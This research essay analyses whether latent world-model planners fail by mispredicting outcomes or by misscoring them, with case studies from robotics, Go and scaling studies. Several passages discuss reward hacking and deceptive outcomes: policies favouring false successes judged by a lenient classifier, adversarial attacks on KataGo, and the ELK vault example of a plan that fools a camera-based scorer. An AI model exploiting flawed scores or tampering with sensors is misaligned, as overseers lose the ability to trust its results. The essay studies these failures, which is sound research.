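In all 67 of DINO-WM's failures on Metaworld, at least one of the planner's own candidates scored as well as or better than the known solution. Jia and colleagues call these "scoring failures", but the term covers any wrong ranking of predicted outcomes, including rankings that are wrong because the predictions were bad. To find the cause, they measured how often the distance gave a successful plan a better score than a failed one. It did so 94 per cent of the time on real outcomes but only 54 per cent of the time on predicted ones, which is hardly better than chance. Most of these failures therefore involved bad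 predictions.

The size of the errors supports the same conclusion. The real outcome of a known solution has a cost of zero, but the outcomes the model predicted for these solutions had a typical cost of 0.58. The planner's own choices had a typical predicted cost of 0.32, so it preferred them, even though they led to worse outcomes. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, two models trained on data from real robots showed the same contrast between real and predicted outcomes.

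In Zhang and Li's Metaworld test, using real outcomes reduced the shortfall only from 0.94 to 0.83, but none of the candidates could reach the goal within the planning horizon, and all came from the same search. Jia and colleagues chose goals that a single plan could reach, which made success and failure easier to tell apart by distance.

Jia and colleagues also deliberately degraded the transition models by storing their weights with fewer bits, while keeping the encoder, the distance and the PushT tasks the same. With DINO-WM, the share of failures in which the planner ranked its own bad plan above the known solution rose from 22 per cent at full precision to 80 per cent at six bits and 100 per cent at three. JEPA-WM was less affected, but its share still reached 73 per cent at four bits. Since only the predictions had changed, this is good evidence that misprediction alone can turn a planner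 that fails by searching badly into one that fails by ranking plans badly.

Ignoring the model's predictions helped where they were unreliable. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, executing the average of 30 similar recorded action sequences solved 127, while using either model to choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. Averaging needs many demonstrations and the final position of the robot's hand, so it isn't a general replacement for planning.

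A repair can improve ranking without improving control. Zhang and Li trained new scores for PointMaze and PushT that ranked fixed plans better, but neither score raised the success rate. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, training a latent model on the outcomes of executing competing plans. This can correct a wrong ranking without identifying its cause, so it doesn't help with diagnosis even when it is useful for control.

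### Video models with separate judges

Some methods train robot policies in generated video. A video model shows the results of the policy's actions, and a separately trained classifier labels each attempt as a success or failure. *GroundedDream* uses this design and improves the video model by comparing its videos with recordings of the same actions. Among related methods, WMPO adapts the video model to the policy's behaviour before training the policy in it, and WoVR studies how reliable such training is when the video model is imperfect.

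On simulator videos, GroundedDream's classifier overestimated the success rate, putting it at 58.4 per cent when the true rate was 55.2 per cent. The way it scores a whole video may add to this leniency on unfamiliar material. It examines 45 windows of 0.4 seconds each and averages the two highest success probabilities, so a bowl that seems to rest on a plate for a moment can outweigh many frames in which it does not. The researchers set the success threshold on simulator videos, which corrects for this leniency only if generated videos produce similar scores.

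The team tested the classifier on imagined videos indirectly. They recorded the actions that a policy took inside the video model, replayed them in the simulator, and checked whether the simulator and the classifier gave the same success or failure result. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives successes and failures equal weight and has a maximum of 100 per cent. During training, agreement rose from 70.0 to 86.2 per cent with GroundedDream's improved video model, and from 63.4 to 80.3 per cent with the original one.

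The rising agreement between the classifier and the simulator is reassuring, because it would probably have fallen if the policy were mainly learning to exploit false successes. But the replay test measures only the total error from prediction and classification. When the classifier labels an attempt a success and it fails in the simulator, either the video showed something that did not happen or the classifier misjudged the video.

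In a separate test, people judged the videos instead of the classifier. They compared generated videos with simulator recordings of the same actions and noted whether the robot grasped and carried a bowl. In one task, the improved model got the grasp right in 23 of 30 cases, and the original model in 20. In the 18 cases where the robot actually grasped the bowl, the improved model correctly showed the result of carrying it 14 times, and the original model 10 times. The samples are small, but the classifier can't have caused these errors.

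Another experiment suggests that unrealistic videos caused many false successes. When the team moved a bowl outside the range of positions used in training, a fixed policy failed all 25 attempts in the simulator. The classifier labelled 9 of 25 imagined attempts as successes with the original video model, and 1 of 25 with the improved model. It had mislabelled about 11 per cent of failures in simulator videos, a rate that would give only two or three false successes in 25 attempts.

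The comparison isn't exact. The policy responded to generated images in one case and simulator images in the other, so its actions may have differed. Some of the extra false successes may also come from classifier errors, if the classifier is less accurate on generated videos.

### A false success that needs two faults

Suppose a robot misses a bowl, but the video model shows the bowl sliding up to the edge of the plate. A person watching the video would see that the bowl isn't on the plate, but the classifier accepts the video as a success. The classifier would have correctly rejected a recording of the real miss.

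| | Classifier's label | Person's label |
|---|---|---|
| Generated video | Success | Failure |
| Recording of the real outcome | Failure | Failure |

Let r be the classifier's label, c the person's label, v the generated video and w the recording, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The two-term identity gives

r(v) − c(w) = [r(v) − r(w)] + [r(w) − c(w)] = 1 + 0

This assigns the whole error to prediction, because the classifier judges the recording correctly. But a person can also judge the generated video, which allows another split:

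r(v) − c(w) = [c(v) − c(w)] + [r(v) − c(v)] = 0 + 1

The prediction term is now zero because the generated video and the recording both show a failure, so the whole error is attributed to the classifier. Both calculations are correct. The false success requires both an unrealistic video and a lenient classifier, and fixing either would remove it.

The second split can't be used with most latent planners, because people can't judge a latent vector by eye. For video models, researchers could fill in all four cells of the table for a large sample of attempts. The diagnosis is clear when both splits assign an error to the same part. This is probably the case for the false successes that people saw in DreamTrue's baseline videos, since such videos would mislead even a perfect judge.

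Training can make such combined errors more common. GroundedDream's policy makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and each is weighted by how its reward compares with the group's average. If seven attempts receive 0 and one false success receives the full reward of 5, the false success gets a weight of about +2.5 and each failure about −0.35. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat actions that the video model and the classifier jointly get wrong. This has much the same effect as a search that picks the most overrated plan.

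Policies trained in the improved video model succeeded more often than those trained in the original. On two simulated tasks, with three training runs each, success rates rose from 72.7 to 88.0 per cent and from 77.3 to 96.7 per cent. On four real-robot tasks, average success rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Each comparison used the same classifier for both models, and the classifier did not judge the final results, so changes in the videos must have produced the gains. The videos could have helped partly by being easier for this classifier to judge, as well as by being more accurate.

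### Go programs that know the rules

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, searches with the exact rules of the game, as AlphaZero does, instead of a learned transition model. The board it computes after any sequence of moves is therefore always correct. Neural networks suggest promising moves and estimate who will win. If one of these estimates is wrong, the cause can't be an inaccurate board.

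KataGo plays far better than any human, but its estimates can still be badly wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then gradually surround it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost the whole group. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

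More search reduced the problem, but the opponent still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Defences have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained opponents won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games against them, respectively. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on surrounding a ring of stones.

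One could object that KataGo did make a prediction error. The rules determine the board that follows from a move, but not which move the opponent will choose. KataGo's search simulates an opponent that plays roughly as KataGo would, and this opponent played very differently. If the concept is "KataGo beats this opponent", the program mispredicted how the game would continue.

This objection is somewhat plausible early in the attack, when KataGo could still save its stones but searches too little of the play that threatens them. It is less plausible once the stones can no longer escape. The opponent can then win whatever KataGo plays, so a confident estimate that KataGo is winning is wrong about the position itself. Recognizing this takes only a correct reading of the board, without predicting the opponent's habits.

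The choice of concept still affects the diagnosis. KataGo's value network learns to predict the results of games that KataGo plays against itself. If another copy of KataGo would also overlook the capture, the network's estimate might be right about a self-play game but wrong about who wins with best play. If the concept is the result of self-play, the network has made no error, and the mistake is to expect the real opponent to play like KataGo. If the concept is who wins with best play, the network has misclassified a board that it was given exactly.

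## Which error grows with model size, data and search

KataGo plays far better than any human, but its value network still gives some boards the wrong value, so greater skill does not by itself eliminate misclassification. Few studies have measured either error across planners of different sizes, so it is harder to tell whether misprediction shrinks faster than misclassification as planners grow.

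### Five sizes of TD-MPC2 on one task

Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks at once in five sizes, from 1 million to 317 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis tested all five on Cheetah, the simulated runner. The main measure, operator error, is similar to the test that compared TD-MPC2 with LeWorldModel, but it applies different functions to the latents.

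For each of 1,500 recorded situations and each function φ, Vakalis computes the error five steps ahead as

e = |φ(predicted latent) − φ(encoded latent)| / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of φ over the encoded outcomes. The functions are the model's reward and value heads, plus the 16 directions in which its encoded latents vary most. Operator error is the root mean square of e over all functions and situations.

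| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.66 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.80 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.70 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.78 |

The value error is the difference between the value head's outputs on the two latents, without the division by σ. The largest model had by far the worst transitions, with an operator error of 2.62 (a constant guess would score about 1), and its return collapsed to 0.9. Across the five sizes, the rank correlation between operator error and return was −0.90, and it stayed at −0.80 or stronger when Vakalis left out any one size.

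The correlation rests on only five models, and one this negative would still turn up about 4 per cent of the time if the two quantities were unrelated. The five models also come from one training recipe, and all of them did badly on Cheetah. On two other tasks, the largest model scored between about 800 and 930, with low operator error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes TD-MPC2's results across all 80 tasks as rising steadily with size under the same training settings. The collapse therefore shows only that a larger model can predict worse on a particular task.

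In an appendix, Vakalis divided the reward error by the normal spread of rewards. The scaled error tracked return as well as operator error did (−0.90), and the reward and value heads together tracked it perfectly (−1.00). This considerably weakens Vakalis's claim that checking the reward error would miss the failure in the sweep because that error stays small at every size. Most of the apparent advantage of operator error came from the scaling.

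The later paper, *The Intervention Gap*, doesn't mention this. In it, Vakalis calls the largest model's reward fit "near-best", but in the earlier table it is the worst of the five. Vakalis also argues that the extra information in operator error comes from latent directions that the value head does not constrain, which is hard to reconcile with two heads that rank the returns perfectly on their own.

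The sweep also doesn't measure misclassification. Operator error and value error compare predicted latents with encoded ones, and Vakalis treats the raw reward error as the unscaled form of the same comparison. The table would therefore look the same whether the largest model's heads scored real outcomes well or badly.

### What "more capable" can mean

The different ways of making a planner more capable should not all affect the two errors alike. The table shows how each change should affect them if nothing else changes.

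| Change | Misprediction | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| More recorded behaviour | Falls where the data resemble the plans | Changes little, unless better latents are easier to score |
| More labels or rewards | Changes little | Falls where the labels are right, but the head copies systematic mistakes |
| Larger model | Usually falls until the data run out | Falls if the head was too simple, but not if the labels are wrong |
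| Longer horizon | Grows as errors compound | Can fall if the planner relies less on its value head |
| More search | Grows in the chosen plan | Grows in the chosen plan |
| Unfamiliar situations | Grows | Grows |

The best evidence on size comes from robotics. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained latent models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. All the models share one frozen encoder, and the planner scores plans by latent distance to a goal image.

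The encoder and the distance are the same at every model size, so a given real outcome has the same classification error whichever model predicted it. Only the predictions can improve with size, and if they do, misclassification must make up a growing share of the error in any fixed set of plans. The paper does not discuss this consequence.

The predictions did improve, and very regularly. Zholus and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and encoded latents over nine steps and fitted the formula

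error = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A fit to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the error of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.001. On recordings from a real robot arm, the fitted curve falls from roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.23 at 10²², while E is about 0.22. More computation would therefore reduce the error only slightly without new data or a different kind of training.

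Larger models also planned better. When the model grew from 4 to 8 billion parameters, success on the real arm rose from 60 to 67 per cent for grasping, from 30 to 50 per cent for lifting, and from 21 to 27 per cent for pick-and-place. The score and the search settings stayed the same, so better predictions are the likely cause. But the larger model still failed nearly three quarters of the pick-and-place attempts, and the study did not test how many of those failures came from the goal distance.

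You and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between validation loss and success, but they compared models with nearly equal losses, whereas Zholus and colleagues varied the training computation almost 5,000-fold. Prediction error can be a good guide to success across such a wide range and still be too coarse to show which of two similar models is better.

Better predictions don't always lead to better plans. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) studied models that infer actions from ordinary video. Predictions generally improved with larger models, longer training and more data. Planning on real-robot recordings improved clearly only with longer training. Larger models improved planning mainly in one of the two versions tested, and there was no significant trend with more data. The paper suggests that the planning tasks were too simple to reveal the improvement. A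 score that could not make use of better predictions would produce the same pattern, but the paper does not report testing this.

If both errors are normal and independent, more search increases them in the same proportion. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the chosen plan's score contained 5.8 points of prediction error and 1.4 of classification error. With a million plans, both grow by half, to 8.7 and 2.2, and their ratio stays at four to one. Search changes the ratio only when the errors differ in some way besides size, such as one having heavier tails.

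The effect of unfamiliar situations is not fully clear. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* compared 30-step rollouts under random actions with rollouts under the actions of each model's own controller, across three kinds of model and three tasks. With one exception, the models predicted no larger a share of the latents' variation on their own controllers' trajectories than on the random ones. The absolute errors on the controllers' trajectories may still have been smaller, because a controller visits a narrower range of states, where the same absolute error is a larger share of the variation.

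### The feedback argument for misclassification

When a robot executes a plan, its sensors record what happened. Training can then compare the record with the prediction and correct the transition model without labels. Correcting the scoring head requires someone to supply the right score. More experience should therefore reduce misprediction but not misclassification.

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a general version of this argument. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back" when those predictions fail. But a system can also have a goal that fits every training case and differs from the intended goal elsewhere, and nothing in its surroundings will correct that. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn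 the errors too.

Soares similarly argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its alignment with what people want. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so they all push a system towards the same skills. The goal the system uses those skills for is a "free parameter", and no comparable force pushes it towards the one its designers intended.

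Both essays concern systems far more capable than any planner measured here, and both rely heavily on an analogy with evolution: natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who invented contraception. A reply to Soares's post objects that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas a model-based AI learns a world model and a reward function separately, then uses both to plan, which is much closer to how a latent planner works. According to the reply, the reward function is still likely to cause the most trouble, because the true reward is complicated and the examples may contain systematic errors. The planning step is less of a concern because the AI can use its world model to test plans in any situation.

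Selection strengthens the argument, because better predictions can increase the classification error in the chosen plan. In the example with 1,000 equally good plans, prediction errors had a standard deviation of 2 and classification errors had one of 1. Suppose more data reduces the first to 0.5 and leaves the scoring head unchanged. The total excess in the chosen plan's score falls from 7.2 to 3.6, so the planner has improved. But the part due to classification rises from 1.4 to 2.9, because the search now selects plans mostly for their classification errors instead of their prediction errors. An engineer who tracked only the classification error in chosen plans would see it double and might wrongly conclude that the head had got worse.

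### A correct prediction that looks good

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a planner in which accurate predictions make this problem worse. The planner guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and scores the predicted video with a network trained on human judgements.

Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave a fake picture in front of the camera. The model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and the scoring network gives the sequence a high score, as a person watching the video would. If the concept is "the diamond is in the vault", this is a misclassification. The model presumably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state to predict the video correctly, but the scoring network didn't use that information.

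One remedy is to train a new head on the model's internal state, using situations simple enough for people to label correctly, but it is unclear what the head would learn. Christiano and colleagues describe two possibilities: a "direct translator", which reports the diamond's location as the model represents it, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both would have the same training loss because they give the same answers in every situation that people can judge.

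These heads resemble heads A and B from the two-term identity, but an engineer who knew the correct label could tell whether A or B was wrong. In the vault, executing the plan doesn't reveal the correct label, because the people who have to label the outcome see only the fake picture. Nobody can therefore calculate the classification term.

More labels of the same kind don't solve the problem. If people sometimes mislabel a video, extra data favours the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces their mistakes. More search produces more cases that people would mislabel, since the planner considers more plans that they can't follow. In this setting, greater capability therefore reduces misprediction but increases misclassification.

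One proposed remedy is to limit the search. If an agent compares only two or three sensible plans, the scoring head has few chances to overrate a bad one, whereas a search for the highest-scoring plan of all will find the plans it overrates most. The problem then moves to the process that generates the plans. If that process is a learned policy, its training has already selected for some property, which may also differ from the intended concept.

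### Where the correction reaches the score too

The feedback argument weakens when the environment keeps supplying the true reward. Atari and DMControl return a reward at every step, so each executed plan can correct the reward head as well as the transition model. The value head learns more slowly because its training targets depend partly on its own estimates of later states, but real rewards eventually reach it too.

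This correction covers only what the agent actually does. Go programs receive the true result of every game they play, but they can still misjudge positions that their own play rarely produces.

The other half of the argument relies on sensors to correct the transition model, but they do so only if training compares predictions with observations or their encodings. MuZero's training makes no such comparison, so the argument gives no reason to expect its predictions to improve faster than its scores.

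Training may not include any executed plans either. Dreamer 4 improved its Minecraft policy entirely in imagination, so when the policy began to do things that were absent from the recordings of human play, nothing corrected the transition model's predictions or the reward head's output on the resulting states. The policy's success shows that neither error was large enough to make it fail along the routes it learned, but not which error was larger. The feedback argument yields no prediction for this kind of training.

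### The case for misprediction

Prediction errors can build up along a rollout, while the scoring head's errors do not. If greater capability means planning over longer horizons, this is a reason to expect prediction errors to grow with capability.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* provides a direct test with TD-MPC2 planners without heads, because they had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing up a pole. These planners matched the full planner's return of about 900 when given the true physical state, but reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole when given camera images, because errors compounded over the longer rollouts.

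Zholus and colleagues met the same difficulty at a much larger scale. They placed a kitchen appliance between a simulated robot arm and its target, so the arm could not reach the target by moving straight towards it. With models trained on two-step rollouts, planning results barely improved with model size, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the team repeated only the last phase of training, using ten-step rollouts and some sharper images, results rose steadily with computation. With models under 300 million parameters, the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance, but with larger ones it began to find a way round at about 10²¹ operations.

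Better training of the transition model stopped the arm from getting stuck at the closest point to its target that it could reach, although the goal distance stayed the same. This failure looks like the result of a bad goal distance, much like the failures in TwoRoom. Sharper images were introduced at the same time and may have contributed, but they also affected the model rather than the rule for scoring plans.

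Harder physical effects needed still more training. No model succeeded at pushing an object towards a target until training had used about 10²² operations, roughly a hundred times as many as simple reaching had needed. The planner also had no learned policy to guide it and drew actions from a uniform distribution, so it could try movements unlike anything in the recordings. On tasks like this, the planner's predictions seem to become unreliable well before anyone can learn much about its score.

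Finally, good concepts may be easy to learn. To predict well in many situations, a model has to represent things that matter in many of them, such as whether a cup is standing or lying down. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners end up with much the same set of such concepts, including many that people use. A scoring head would then only have to find the right concept among those the model already represents. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar hope, that the most natural way for a head to answer questions is to translate what the model already represents.

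Identifying the concept among the latent features could take few labels. Suppose the latents contain a million candidate features, one of which is the concept, and each of the others matches it half the time. After 30 correct labels, the expected number of wrong features that still fit is about 0.001. Better predictions would then lead to better scores with almost no extra labeling.

The same calculation shows that a close imitation of the concept can be hard to rule out. A feature such as "appears on camera to be on the shelf" might agree with "on the shelf" in 999 of 1,000 cases. It would then have a 97 per cent chance of fitting all 30 labels, and reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 4,600 labels. If it agrees in every case that people can label correctly, no number of correct labels will rule it out. So under the hypothesis, the concept is easy to find among unrelated features,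 but not among close imitations such as the human simulator.

Experiments on small planners support the idea that a model can learn a relevant concept without rewards. LeWorldModel learned the agent's position in TwoRoom this way, but its goal distance gave position almost no weight. A model can therefore represent the right concept and still be used with a score that largely ignores it. Position in a small maze is also a far simpler concept than whether a person would approve of an outcome if they knew all the facts.

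The wider debate about AI alignment divides similarly. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of that debate, contrasts Soares's view with an essay by Beren Millidge, which argues that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. On the optimistic view, an AI that is robustly motivated to be helpful can apply this motive in many kinds of situations. The pessimistic reply in the review is that training may not have produced that motive. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. For a latent planner, supervision means correct labels for the plans it chooses, so the review's explanation fits the feedback argument well.

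### When the two errors move together

Both cases assume that one error can change while the other stays put. In many planners, one encoder serves both the transition model and the scoring head, and training adjusts all of them at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified list of TD-MPC2's losses, which add up to

L = (r̂ − r)² + (Q̂ − y)² + ‖ẑ − z‖²

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and r the real one, Q̂ is the predicted value and y its training target, ẑ is the predicted latent, and z is the encoding of the next observation, which training treats as fixed. All three terms affect the encoder, so a larger encoder can improve both the predictions and the scores.

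*Understanding the limits of latent world models* shows how strong this link can be. In one experiment, it gave LeWorldModel the true physical state of CartPole, scrambled by up to three layers of a reversible function. A perfect encoder could have undone the scrambling. The planner scored plans by decoding physical states from the latents. With more layers, predictions became less accurate and the return fell. The error in decoded positions also rose, from about 0.5 per cent with one layer, where the planner still solved the task, to above 1.5 per cent with two, where it failed. The harder encoding problem had worsened both the predictions and the information available for scoring plans.

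In such a planner, the answer to "which error grew?" may be that both did. In some planners the question has no answer at all. Suppose a small model's score for a certain plan is wrong by 0.6 and a large model's by 0.3. Heads A and B, which score every predicted latent alike, could then split these errors in opposite ways:

| | Prediction error, small model | Prediction error, large model | Classification error, small model | Classification error, large model |
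|---|---|---|---|---|
| With head A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| With head B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

As the model grows, misprediction shrinks and misclassification increases with head A, while the reverse happens with head B. A consistency loss reduces how much these trends depend on the choice of head, and so does an outside readout that engineers have checked on both kinds of latent.

Errors are harder to compare across the five TD-MPC2 models because each has its own encoder. Vakalis measured each model along the directions in which its own latents vary, so those directions differ between rows of the table, although dividing by σ makes the rows more comparable. RoboJEPA's frozen encoder avoids this problem because every model size predicts the same vectors. But the encoder can't improve with the rest of the model, so RoboJEPA's results don't show how errors change together when everything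 is trained at once.

### What the answer depends on

In planners whose latents are tied to observations, whether prediction or classification errors dominate depends on how fast data grows relative to the planning horizon. Suppose the prediction error in a score has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step planned ahead, which halves with every tenfold increase in data, while the classification error has a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. At ten steps, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1 and accounts for four fifths of the variance. With 100 times as much data, its standard deviation falls to 0.25, and classification error accounts for four fifths. If the planner then looks 40 steps ahead, the standard deviation of the prediction error returns to 1, and it again accounts for most of the variance.

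This argument depends mainly on the assumption that classification errors stay fixed. That is reasonable when the labels come from a fixed set of demonstrations, as in DiWA, or from people who see only what a camera shows. Misclassification should then be the larger source of error once predictions are accurate over the horizon the task needs. The conclusion fails if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for the concept and the labels rule out its close imitations, because the head would then improve along with the latents.

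When the environment gives the true reward for every executed plan, classification errors shrink too. Prediction errors are then more likely than classification errors to dominate at longer horizons. This holds only if the planner executes enough of the kinds of plans its search prefers, and it gives little reason to expect the same for plans the agent has never tried.

For planners like Dreamer 4, which improve without acting, the coverage of the recordings limits how far both errors can fall, and neither argument is a reason to expect one error to dominate. Planners like MuZero have no consistency loss, so engineers would need a trustworthy readout before they could interpret a trend in either error.

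Part of this would be unusually easy to test in RoboJEPA's simulated kitchens. Researchers could run a fixed set of candidate plans and compare the goal distance of each actual outcome with how well the plan did. Because all the models share one encoder and one distance, this single measurement of classification error would apply at every size from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. Measuring each model's prediction error on the same plans would then show at what size, if any, classification error becomes the larger problem.
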